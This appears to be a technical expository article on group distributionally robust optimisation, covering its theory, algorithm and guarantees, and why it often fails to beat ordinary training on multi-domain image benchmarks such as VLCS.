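# Group distributionally robust optimisation and its failures on image benchmarks with several domains

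## Groups, domains and how models are tested on unseen ones

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) is a way of training a machine-learning model when the training data fall into known groups. Ordinary training lowers the model's average error over all the examples, while Group DRO lowers its error on whichever group currently has the highest error. Researchers developed it for models that do well overall but fail badly on a minority of cases, and it helps a great deal when the data contain a known misleading cue. In image benchmarks with several domains, a model learns from a few collections of images and then has to classify images from a new one. On these benchmarks, Group DRO often does no better than ordinary training, and sometimes does worse.

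### Average loss and the worst group

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each possible label. The loss measures how wrong that output is for one example. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

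Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n training examples, each an image xᵢ with a label yᵢ, ERM looks for the model f with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Every example has the same weight in this sum, so a group that makes up 5% of the examples gets 5% of the total weight. A model can have a very high loss on that group and still have a low average loss.

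Take an invented case. Two models sort 1,000 test photographs into cars and boats, and most of the boats are on water.

| Group | Test images | Model A correct | Model B correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars on roads | 500 | 490 (98%) | 470 (94%) |
| Boats on water | 450 | 441 (98%) | 423 (94%) |
| Boats on land | 50 | 20 (40%) | 43 (86%) |
| All images | 1,000 | 951 (95.1%) | 936 (93.6%) |

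Average accuracy, the share of all test images that a model classifies correctly, is 1.5 percentage points higher for model A than for model B. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one group, is 40% for A and 86% for B. Anyone who compared only average accuracy would choose A and miss its poor performance on boats on land.

Model A has probably learned to associate water with the label "boat". This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in most of the training data but not in general. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds to study such correlations. Its images combine photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land, mostly in the expected pairing. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ERM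 model reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst group.

Large neural networks can fit all their training examples, even unusual ones. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, group DRO has little worst-group loss left to reduce, even though the model may still fail on new images from rare groups. Regularisation stops a model from fitting its training data so exactly, for example by penalising large parameter values or ending training early. Group DRO turned out to need stronger regularisation than image models usually get.

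Label noise is a separate problem, in which some labels are wrong or incomplete. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, give the example of sketches of dogs and horses, which people can mistake for one another. If an annotator has labelled a dog as a horse, a model that recognises dogs well has a high loss on that picture, and it can remove that loss only by memorising the picture, since no general rule about dogs and horses will do so. A group's loss can therefore be high because the model does badly on the group or because the group's labels are bad, and the loss alone does not distinguish the two.

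### New proportions and new domains

A group is any labelled part of the training data. Waterbirds has four, one for each combination of bird type and background. A domain is a source or style of images with its own distribution, such as one photo collection or all the cartoons in a dataset. Researchers normally apply Group DRO to domain benchmarks by treating each training domain as a group.

Test data can differ from training data in two ways. In a subpopulation shift, every group was present in training and only the proportions change. Suppose the car-and-boat models are used at a boatyard in winter, where half the pictures show boats on land. Model A's average accuracy drops from 95.1% to 69%, and model B's drops from 93.6% to 90%, even though none of the pictures are of a new kind. Sagawa and colleagues write the possible test distributions as mixtures Σ q_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution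 of group g and the shares q_g can be any non-negative numbers that sum to one. If the accuracy within each group stays the same, average accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, whatever the shares. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a natural measure to use when the proportions are uncertain.

Now suppose the test images are pencil drawings of cars and boats. No mixture of the three training groups produces a pencil drawing, so we can't predict either model's accuracy on these images from the 40% or the 86% in the table. This is the setting of domain generalisation, in which a model learns from several training domains and has to predict well on one it has never seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes it from domain adaptation, where the model gets unlabelled images from the test domain during training. Because a domain generalisation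 method gets no data from the test domain, it must assume that something stays constant from the training domains to the new one. Methods differ in what they assume stays constant, and nobody can check the assumption in advance.

### The photographs in VLCS

VLCS, the benchmark at the centre of the Group DRO question, takes its name from the initials of the four existing photograph collections it combines: VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09. Later papers commonly credit the benchmark to *Unbiased Metric Learning* by Fang, Xu and Rockmore (2013). VLCS has 10,729 images in the five classes that the collections share: bird, car, chair, dog and person.

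| Source | Images | Typical picture | Largest class relative to smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VOC2007 | 3,376 | Scene | 4.6 times |
| SUN09 | 3,282 | Scene | 61.9 times |
| LabelMe | 2,656 | Scene | 28.9 times |
| Caltech101 | 1,415 | Single object | 13.0 times |

The sizes come from *Prompt Vision Transformer for Domain Generalization* (2022), and LabelMe makes up the rest of the total. Some papers report fewer images for VLCS. *Soft Prompt Generation for Domain Generalization* (2024), for instance, lists 7,510, but its count for each source is 70% of the one above, so this appears to be a training split of the same collection.

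Since every image in VLCS is a photograph, its domains differ less visibly than photographs and cartoons do. *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains* (2019) attributes the differences to camera type and composition. The most obvious difference is between Caltech101 and the other three sources. *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) describes the Caltech101 images as centred on an object and the others as centred on a scene. For example, a chair is the main subject of its picture in Caltech101 but may be one of many items in a scene.

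The class proportions also differ widely. The last column of the table comes from *Domain-Agnostic Feature Modulation for Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization* (2025). In SUN09 the most common class has about 62 times as many images as the rarest, compared with fewer than five times in VOC2007. When the sources serve as its groups, Group DRO can put more weight on SUN09 as a whole, but it can't separately weight the rarest class within SUN09. A source's average loss also mostly reflects its most common classes.

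Four other benchmarks are usually used alongside VLCS. PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes, such as dog, guitar and house, and its four domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. OfficeHome has 15,588 images of everyday objects in 65 classes. Its domains are art, clip art, photographs and product pictures, which *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) describes as white-background images from vendors' websites. TerraIncognita has 24,788 photographs of wildlife in ten classes, taken by automatic cameras at four locations, and each location is a domain. DomainNet is the largest, with 586,575 images in 345 classes, and its domains are clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still uses all five benchmarks.

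What distinguishes one domain from another depends on the benchmark. According to *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), it is the source dataset in VLCS, the camera location in TerraIncognita and the style in the other three. A larger visible change does not necessarily make a benchmark harder. *Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery* (2021) calls PACS and OfficeHome more challenging than VLCS because they include paintings and drawings. The ERM models of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were less accurate on OfficeHome than on VLCS, but they were more accurate on PACS, even though PACS has more classes than VLCS. Something other than artistic style must therefore be lowering accuracy on VLCS.

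### Leaving one domain out

A benchmark with four domains allows four tests on an unseen one. Researchers choose one domain to hold out, train a model on the other three, and measure its accuracy on the held-out domain. Then they start afresh with a different domain held out. On VLCS the rounds are:

- train on LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007, test on Caltech101
- train on Caltech101, SUN09 and VOC2007, test on LabelMe
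- train on Caltech101, LabelMe and VOC2007, test on SUN09
- train on Caltech101, LabelMe and SUN09, test on VOC2007

The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the four accuracies. In the 2020 experiments of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, ERM scored 97.6% on Caltech101, 63.3% on LabelMe, 72.2% on SUN09 and 76.4% on VOC2007, which average to 77.4%. Each domain counts for a quarter of this average, however many images it has, whereas "average accuracy" in the boats and cars example was an average over images. Equal weighting raises the score because Caltech101 is both the smallest domain and the easiest. Weighting the same four results by the number of images would give about 74.7%.

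Researchers also need to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that are not learned during training, and to decide which checkpoint of a model to keep. This is called model selection, and it is not supposed to use the held-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz set aside 20% of the images in each domain for model selection. One of the selection rules they compare is called leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, a name that is easy to confuse with holding out a domain for testing. This rule compares settings by leaving out each training domain in turn, while the test domain stays hidden throughout.

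An "unseen" domain is not entirely new to the model either, because the standard image model in these comparisons, ResNet-50, is pretrained on the large ImageNet collection before it is trained on any of the benchmark's domains. It has therefore already learned a good deal about what objects look like in photographs. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* reports that a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, without this pretraining, averaged 55.2% on VLCS and 36.3% on PACS. Much of the accuracy on a held-out domain comes from pretraining, and a method such as Group DRO can only change what the later training adds.

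The same photographs can also be used for the other kind of test. *Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Learning by Augmenting Disentangled Representations* (2022) uses *VLCS-LT*, a variant of VLCS with training images removed to make some classes rare. In its subpopulation-shift version, the test set has ten images of every class from each of the four sources. The model has trained on all four, so only the frequency of each kind of picture changes between training and testing. In the standard VLCS procedure, the model trains on three sources and is tested on the fourth.

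### Why the benchmark results are a puzzle

On VLCS, Group DRO normally treats the three training sources as three groups. During training, it gives more weight to sources with higher loss. This might help on the unseen fourth source, since a model that does tolerably on all three seems less likely to do badly there than one that does well on two and poorly on the third.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training methods under identical conditions. When they chose settings using images from the training domains, Group DRO had a lower average accuracy than ERM on all five benchmarks. The gap was 0.2 percentage points on VLCS, well within the noise, but 7.5 on DomainNet. They also note that in these benchmarks, unlike artificial ones built around a misleading colour, the domain probably doesn't affect which label is correct for an image. VLCS has nothing like the backgrounds deliberately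 added to the Waterbirds images.

The pattern is not uniform. *Domain-Agnostic Feature Modulation for Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization* compared Group DRO with ERM using only five labelled images per class. Group DRO scored higher on VLCS (69.8% to 67.2%) and lower on PACS (48.2% to 51.2%). These differences are not large compared with the variation between runs, and training on so few labels is unusual. A method built for robustness to shifts between groups still often fails to beat ordinary training when the groups are domains and the test domain is new, and this needs explaining.

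## Theory: how Group DRO works and what it guarantees

Group DRO is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst test distribution in a set of possible ones. The guarantee therefore depends on which distributions are in the set. Group DRO uses a different set because an earlier one was too broad to be useful for classification.

### From a ball of distributions to mixtures of groups

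Write θ for a model's parameters, ℓ(θ; x, y) for its loss on an image x with label y, and 𝒬 for the set of test distributions on which the model should do well. DRO looks for the parameters that solve

min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

where E_Q is the average over the distribution Q. If the real test distribution is in 𝒬, its expected loss cannot exceed the maximum. If it is outside 𝒬, the maximum gives no such limit.

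One natural choice for 𝒬 is a ball containing every distribution within a distance δ of the training distribution. The distance is usually an f-divergence, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A ball of this kind contains only reweighted versions of the training data, in which examples can become more or less common but no new kinds of example appear. The worst distribution in the ball puts the most weight on the examples with the highest loss.

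Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that such a ball achieves little in classification. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst distribution moves weight from right answers to wrong ones, and the amount it can move depends only on δ and the share of wrong answers. As long as the worst-case error rate stays below 100%, a model with a lower ordinary error rate also has a lower worst-case error rate, so minimising the worst case gives the classifier that is best on the training distribution.

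Training uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead of the error rate, but this doesn't remove the problem. For binary classification, Hu and colleagues showed that ERM with a steeper loss could converge to any solution that worst-case training converges to. A steeper loss penalises badly misclassified examples more heavily, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers without making it robust to a change of distribution.

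Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) met a similar problem with text in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They wanted a language model that would work on any sufficiently large subset of its training sentences, but the worst subset can consist entirely of garbled sentences, which no realistic test set would resemble. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A model trained only on restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, and ordinary training on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news gave 43. Training for the worst subset of sentences gave more than 80.

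Both teams responded by allowing only the proportions of whole groups to change. Hu and colleagues kept the divergence ball but held the distribution within each group fixed. For one common divergence and a small radius δ, their worst-case loss equals the average loss plus √δ times the standard deviation of the group losses, so it penalises uneven performance across groups. They tested linear models on census data, with the two income classes as groups. Their method reduced the worst-case error under a change in class proportions from 30.4% with ERM to 19.1%, but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. Using the ball over single examples left both errors almost the same as with ERM.

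Oren and colleagues used topics as their groups and capped how far each topic's share could rise above its share in training. Sagawa and colleagues removed the cap, so their set contains every mixture Σ q_g P_g. This set allows much larger shifts than a small ball does, but the examples within each group keep their relative frequencies, so the worst case cannot put extra weight on only a few strange images.

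### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Let L_g(θ) be the expected loss on group g. The loss on a mixture is Σ q_g L_g(θ), a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Suppose three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. An equal mixture has a loss of 0.53, and a mixture of 10% of the second group and 90% of the third has a loss of 0.86. The third group alone has a loss of 0.9, and no mixture does worse. The objective of Group DRO is therefore

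min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, a 2025 paper on regression, proves the same equivalence for several other measures of risk. The equivalence fails if the groups' weights are capped. In the example above, if no group may have more than half the weight, the worst mixture is half the second group and half the third, with a loss of 0.70. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, suggest such a cap for cases where a few outlier groups would otherwise dominate training.

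A given model usually has a single worst group, but the model that minimises the worst-group loss often has two or more groups tied for worst. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and its losses on two groups are θ² and 4(θ − 1)². Minimising the average loss gives θ = 0.8, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16. Group DRO gives θ = 2/3, where both losses are 0.44 and moving θ in either direction would raise one of them. Compared with minimising the average, Group DRO lowers the worst loss from 0.64 to 0.44 and raises the average from 0.40 to 0.44.

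The expected losses L_g are unknown, so Group DRO minimises the highest average training loss of any group. This requires group labels for the training examples but not for the test examples. A group's loss on new examples can be much higher than its training loss. The objective itself does not control this difference, called the generalisation gap.

### The algorithm

Training keeps a weight q_g for each group alongside the model's parameters and updates both in turn. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. With all groups measured at every step, one step goes as follows:

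1. Measure the average loss L_g of each group with the current model.
2. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η L_g), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide every weight by their total, so that they sum to one again.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers Σ q_g L_g, the loss under the new weights.

The weight updates increase Σ q_g L_g and the parameter updates decrease it, so theorists often analyse the method as a two-player game.

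In this example, the three losses above stay fixed at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights start equal, and η is 0.01. After 300 steps, the multipliers are exp(0.6) = 1.82, exp(1.5) = 4.48 and exp(2.7) = 14.88. Dividing each by their sum, 21.18, gives the weights in the table.

| Steps | Weight, loss 0.2 | Weight, loss 0.5 | Weight, loss 0.9 | Weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
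| 100 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 300 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Only the differences between losses affect the weights, because adding 1 to all three losses would multiply every weight by the same factor, which step 3 would cancel. Even small differences add up. If one group's loss stays 0.01 above another's, then after 30,000 steps at this step size it has about 20 times the other's weight. The extra weight is useful if training can reduce the higher loss, but harmful otherwise.

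The weights also respond slowly, because they depend on the sum of all past losses. Suppose that after 300 steps the third group's loss drops from 0.9 to 0.3, while the second group's stays at 0.5. The second group now has the higher loss, but its weight takes another 600 steps to catch up, and until then training still favours the third group.

Sagawa and colleagues' published algorithm needs less computation per step. It picks one group at random, draws an example from it, updates only that group's weight, renormalises the weights, and multiplies the example's gradient by the new weight. With three groups, it updates each weight about every third step, so reaching the table's 300-step weights would take about 900 steps. In practice, they used small batches instead of single examples, and their runs took less than 5% longer than ERM for the same number of passes through the data.

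An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues gave the topics with the highest average loss so far as much weight as the cap allowed, and almost ignored the rest. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings. Their algorithm instead multiplies each group's weight by exp(η L_g), which changes the weights gradually and also allowed them to prove convergence.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, analyse the version that updates all the group weights at once. They give each example in group g the weight q_g/n_g, where q_g is the group's weight and n_g is its number of training examples. In Waterbirds, equal group weights already count each image of a waterbird on land about 21 times as heavily as ERM does. Differences in loss between groups then change the weights further.

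### What the convergence bound covers

Sagawa and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges when the loss is convex in the parameters. Convex means that the loss halfway between two parameter settings is never higher than the average of the losses at the two settings. Logistic regression meets this condition and neural networks don't. With m groups and T steps, the bound is

E[ε_T] ≤ 2m √(10 (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T)

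ε_T is the worst-group loss of the model whose parameters are the average over all T steps, minus the lowest worst-group loss that any allowed model can reach. B_Θ is an upper limit on the length of the parameter vector, B_∇ on how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and B_ℓ on the loss itself. The expectation E on the left is over the random choice of examples.

Halving the error takes four times as many steps. If all three constants are 1, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 after about 76,000 steps with three groups, and after about 402,000 with six. These step counts are upper limits, and training often needs fewer.

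Soma and colleagues found algorithms whose bounds are smaller by a factor of roughly √m. They sample groups in proportion to their current weights instead of equally often. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on the better of their two bounds by more than a constant factor. An algorithm must identify the group with the highest loss, and with T examples spread over m groups, at least one group gets too few examples to detect a small difference. On census data with six groups and linear models, their algorithms converged faster than the original. For the three training domains of VLCS, though, √m is only about 1.7. The theory covers convex losses, but it suggests that slow convergence of the group weights is unlikely to be the main reason for Group DRO's results on VLCS.

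The bound has several limitations for image models. It applies to the averaged parameters, whereas researchers normally keep the parameters from a single checkpoint. It is relative to the best available model, whose worst-group loss may itself be high. When training reuses the same images, the bound limits the loss on those images but not on new ones from the same groups. It gives no guarantee for a test domain that isn't a mixture of the training groups, as in VLCS.

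Convexity is the hardest condition to drop. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that most guarantees for DRO still require it. They add that general methods for non-convex problems of this kind guarantee only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and such a point can still be a poor model. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) also addresses the non-convex case and treats Group DRO as one of its applications, under an extra condition on the shape of the objective.

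### Can fixed weights do the same job?

Importance weighting is a simpler method that chooses the group weights once and trains on the weighted average loss. A common choice is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's size.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses and under mild conditions, the Group DRO solution also minimises the average loss under some fixed set of group weights. In the example with losses θ² and 4(θ − 1)², the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the weighted average is lowest at θ = 2/3, which is also the Group DRO solution. The proof uses the fact that, in convex problems, the lowest worst-case loss is the same whether one chooses the model or the weights first.

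In general, finding those weights is as hard as solving Group DRO itself. In the example, the first group needs twice the weight of the second even though both have the same loss at the solution, so the groups' sizes and final losses do not determine the weights.

Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. A middle value of the parameter has a worst loss of 0.6, the lowest possible. Two other values each do well on a different point but have a loss of 1.0 on the other. For simplicity, assume the loss on the favoured point is zero. Whatever the weights, one of the two points has at least half the total weight. The parameter value that favours that point has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, which is lower than the middle value's weighted loss under any weights. Minimising a fixed weighted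 average therefore always leads to one of the two lopsided solutions instead of the middle one.

Neural network losses are not convex, so Group DRO can in principle find models that no fixed weighting would. The counterexample doesn't show how often this happens in real networks. Sagawa and colleagues found that weighting by inverse group size came close to Group DRO on their two image datasets but fell behind ERM on a language task.

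### When the network fits every training example

When a network fits its training data, Group DRO has little loss left to reduce. Losses are never negative, so if a group makes up a share p of the training data, its average loss is at most 1/p times the overall average. For the smallest group in Waterbirds, 1/p is about 86, so once ERM has reduced the overall average loss to 0.0001, that group's average loss is at most 0.0086.

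This shows only that the same models are optimal for ERM and Group DRO. Many different networks fit the training data perfectly, so Group DRO could still find a better one than ERM does. Zhai and colleagues proved that in some important cases the two methods find the same one.

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. The gradient for one example is a multiple of that example's input vector, so gradient descent can only change the parameters by adding multiples of the training inputs. Group weights change these multiples but not the set of directions in which the parameters can move.

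Suppose two groups have one example each. The inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the correct outputs are 1 and −1, and the parameters start at zero. Training can only produce parameters of the form a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1). Fitting the first example requires 2a + b = 1 and fitting the second requires a + 2b = −1, so a = 1 and b = −1. If training fits both examples, the parameters must therefore end at (1, −1, 0) whichever group had more weight, and the weights affect only the path the parameters take and how quickly they get there.

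Zhai and colleagues checked this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

The proof that the training loss reaches zero requires the weights to settle at fixed positive values. The update rule suggests why they do. Once a group's loss is zero, its multiplier is exp(0) = 1, which has no effect. If the earlier losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 each shrink by 1% per step, they add up to 20, 50 and 90 over the whole of training, the same totals as 100 steps at the original values. The weights therefore stop at about 0.23, 0.31 and 0.46, whereas the worst group's weight reached 0.98 when its loss stayed fixed.

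A similar result holds for fully connected networks trained with squared loss. As the width grows, the outputs of ERM and Group DRO on any test input become the same. Zhai and colleagues prove a version for linear classifiers trained with logistic loss. The parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which separates the two classes by the widest margin. That direction doesn't depend on the weights given to the training examples, provided that none of them shrinks to zero.

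Mild regularisation doesn't help much. If a wide network with a penalty on large parameter changes still reaches a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε. In the experiment with six digits, all three methods reached the same solution under a small penalty. They reached different solutions when the penalty was 100 times as large, but the training loss no longer reached zero. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that strong regularisation is needed in much larger networks.

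The theorems don't apply directly to ResNet-50, which is neither linear nor extremely wide and which researchers rarely train to convergence. But they explain why a method designed for the worst group can behave like ERM. They also suggest that pretraining can matter more than group weights, because the solution in these theorems depends on both the starting point and the training examples.

The stronger regularisation causes a problem when some labels are wrong. It prevents the network from memorising those labels, so their loss remains in the group's average and keeps raising the group's weight.

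### An adjustment for small groups

Regularisation narrows the generalisation gap, but not equally for every group. When Group DRO was trained on Waterbirds with a strong penalty, its accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Two groups with the same training loss can therefore have very different test losses.

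Sagawa and colleagues allow for this by adding a term to each group's training loss:

min over θ of max over g of { L̂_g(θ) + C/√n_g }

Here L̂_g is the average training loss of group g, n_g is its number of training examples, and C is a constant the researcher has to tune. Many theoretical upper bounds on the generalisation gap shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the added term is a rough estimate of the gap. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also finds that the guarantee for Group DRO depends on the size of the smallest group, through a measure of how much the model changes when one training example changes.

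With C = 2, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 examples and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500. The small group's training loss must therefore be about 0.23 lower for the two adjusted losses to be equal. If C is too large, small groups improve but large groups do worse. Adding the same kind of term to ERM would not affect training, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

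The adjustment affects training only by changing the group weights. If the network already fits every example, the gradients are zero and reweighting the groups cannot change the model, so the adjustment also needs strong regularisation.

Adding the group adjustment C/√n_g to each source's loss, where n_g is the number of training images from that source, would make little difference on VLCS. With C = 2 and the full size of each source, the adjustment is 0.05 for Caltech101, the smallest, and 0.03 for VOC2007, the largest. It also estimates the gap between the training loss and the loss on new images from the same source, so it can't be computed for a source that was absent from training.

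### Recent theory on statistical error and noisy labels

Even with perfect optimisation, estimating the worst-case loss from a limited sample introduces error. In an early analysis of linear models, Hu and colleagues showed that this error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of training examples. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data at that rate, and four times as much at the usual rate of N^(−1/2). They note that a more specific analysis might recover the usual rate.

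The number of groups matters less. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves that when a predictor has to do well on each of m groups, its error must, in the worst case, grow by a factor of about √(log m), even if it is compared with only two simple rules. With natural logarithms, the factor is about 1.05 for three groups and 2.0 for 64, so it can't explain much on VLCS, where the groups are three photo collections.

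The weights can be hard to estimate. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant for domain adaptation, where unlabelled data from the test domain are available. This variant takes its inputs from the test domain and considers every mixture of the source domains' rules for assigning labels to inputs. The paper's estimates converge quickly, but their errors often don't follow the normal distribution that standard confidence intervals assume. This can happen when the sources are very similar, because chance differences between samples then determine which mixture looks worst. It can also happen when one source differs so much that it receives nearly all the weight.

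The variant reduces to Group DRO when all the sources and the test domain have the same distribution of inputs. VLCS mixes object-centred and scene-centred sources, so it doesn't meet that condition. The analysis therefore doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the final group weights of a single training run.

Cao and colleagues give a new guarantee for learning with noisy labels. Their model is a single artificial neuron, about the simplest non-convex case, and the labels may be wrong in any way. Let OPT be the worst-group squared loss of the best possible neuron. Under certain conditions on the input distribution, their algorithm finds parameters whose squared distance from the best ones is at most C · OPT + ε. Here C is a constant greater than 1, unrelated to the C in the group adjustment, and ε is an error that shrinks with more data.

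If some neuron fits every group almost perfectly, OPT is close to zero and the guarantee is strong. But OPT is a maximum over groups, so one badly labelled group can make it large and weaken the guarantee for the whole model, even if the labels in every other group are clean. More data reduces ε but not C · OPT. No efficient algorithm can achieve C = 1 in this setting, even with a single group.

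## Theory: when the highest loss is the wrong guide

Group DRO trains a model to minimise the highest loss among the training groups. This usually raises the average loss, and it does not limit the loss on every new domain. The group with the highest loss may also be one on which no model could do much better.

### The cost to the average

Write A(θ) = Σ p_g L_g(θ) for the average loss on the training population, where p_g is group g's share of it, and W(θ) for the highest group loss. Let θ_A be the parameters that minimise A, the aim of ERM, and θ_W the parameters that minimise W, the aim of Group DRO. Then

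A(θ_A) ≤ A(θ_W) ≤ W(θ_W) ≤ W(θ_A)

The first inequality holds because θ_A minimises the average loss, the second because an average cannot exceed its largest term, and the third because θ_W minimises the worst-group loss. So on the training population, ERM has an average loss no higher than Group DRO's and a worst-group loss no lower. In the earlier example with losses θ² and 4(θ − 1)², the four values are 0.40, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.64.

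Minimising the worst-group loss W instead of the average loss A raises the average by A(θ_W) − A(θ_A), which is at most W(θ_W) − A(θ_A). This bound is small if some model brings every group's loss close to ERM's average, and large if one group's loss is high under every model. If a single model has the lowest possible loss on every group, it minimises both A and W, so minimising the worst-group loss need not raise the average.

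Minimising W can also leave other groups with higher losses than necessary, because W depends only on the highest group loss. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* describes this problem for decision trees, which divide the possible inputs into regions and make one prediction in each. If a region contains no examples from the worst domain, any prediction there gives the same W, as long as no other domain becomes the new worst. The paper's method therefore starts from the ordinary forest's predictions and tends to stay near them in such regions.

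The inequalities apply to the losses of exact minimisers, and the order can be different for accuracy after regularised training. Sagawa and colleagues trained both methods on Waterbirds with a strong penalty on large parameters and measured an average test accuracy of 96.6% for Group DRO and 95.7% for ERM.

### Mixtures of training domains and the domain left out

Neither ordering has to hold on a new domain. Suppose a researcher holds out Caltech101 and trains two models on the other three VLCS sources, with these invented losses:

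| Model | VOC2007 | SUN09 | LabelMe | Average | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Group DRO | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

On any mixture of the three sources, the Group DRO model's loss is 0.80 and the ERM model's is at most 1.00. But when VOC2007 and SUN09 supply equal shares of the test images, Group DRO has the lower loss only if LabelMe supplies more than about 56% of them.

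Caltech101 is not a mixture of the three training sources. In a mixture, the average of any measurable quantity lies between the lowest and highest source averages. If the labelled object filled 10%, 15% and 25% of the picture on average in the three sources, no mixture could average 60%, but a collection centred on single objects, such as Caltech101, might well do so. Even a test set made up entirely of VOC2007 photographs can fall outside the mixtures, for instance if someone keeps only the close-ups, because a mixture preserves the proportions of different kinds of picture within each source.

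The training losses do not bound the loss on a domain that is not a mixture of the training groups. On Caltech101, the ERM model's loss could be 0.15 and the Group DRO model's 0.30, or the reverse, and either result would be consistent with the table. An unseen domain also need not be harder than the training domains. In the 2020 experiments of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, ERM was far more accurate on held-out Caltech101 than on any other held-out source. Group DRO cannot protect a difficult group that is absent from training, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a method for shifts between observed groups.

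One response is to enlarge the set of test distributions. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, allow the shares of the domains to be slightly negative, as long as they still sum to one. This amounts to assuming that the new domain may continue the differences among the training domains a little further. If no share may fall below −α and there are m training domains, the worst case becomes

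(1 + mα) max L_g − α Σ L_g

With α = 0.2, the limit for the ERM model in the table rises from 1.00 to 1.18. The Group DRO model's limit stays at 0.80 because its three losses are equal, which leaves no differences to extrapolate. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, point out that the worst case is still one of a finite number of combinations, each determined by a single training domain. A new photo collection may differ from the old ones in a way that none of these combinations covers.

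Krueger and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits in which colour predicted the label better than shape did in both training domains. In the test domain, the link between colour and label was reversed. A penalty on differences between the training losses pushed the model to ignore colour. Group DRO would select the penalty strength with the lowest worst-case training loss, but this did not give the best performance on the test domain. Better test performance required higher training losses. VLCS has no such deliberately misleading colour, but the experiment shows that the model with the lowest worst-case training loss is not always the best on a new domain.

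A different kind of guarantee becomes possible if the training and test domains are all random draws from one large population of domains. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) bounds how far ERM falls short of the best available model on average over that population. With n training domains and m examples in each, the bound includes the term

2√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

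and holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For three domains and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 1.57, which is no help when the loss lies between 0 and 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 740 domains, and more images per domain would not change it. The paper argues that a method claiming to beat ERM in theory should either converge faster than this or use models that provably extrapolate to new domains. The convergence bound for Group DRO does neither, since it concerns the training groups.

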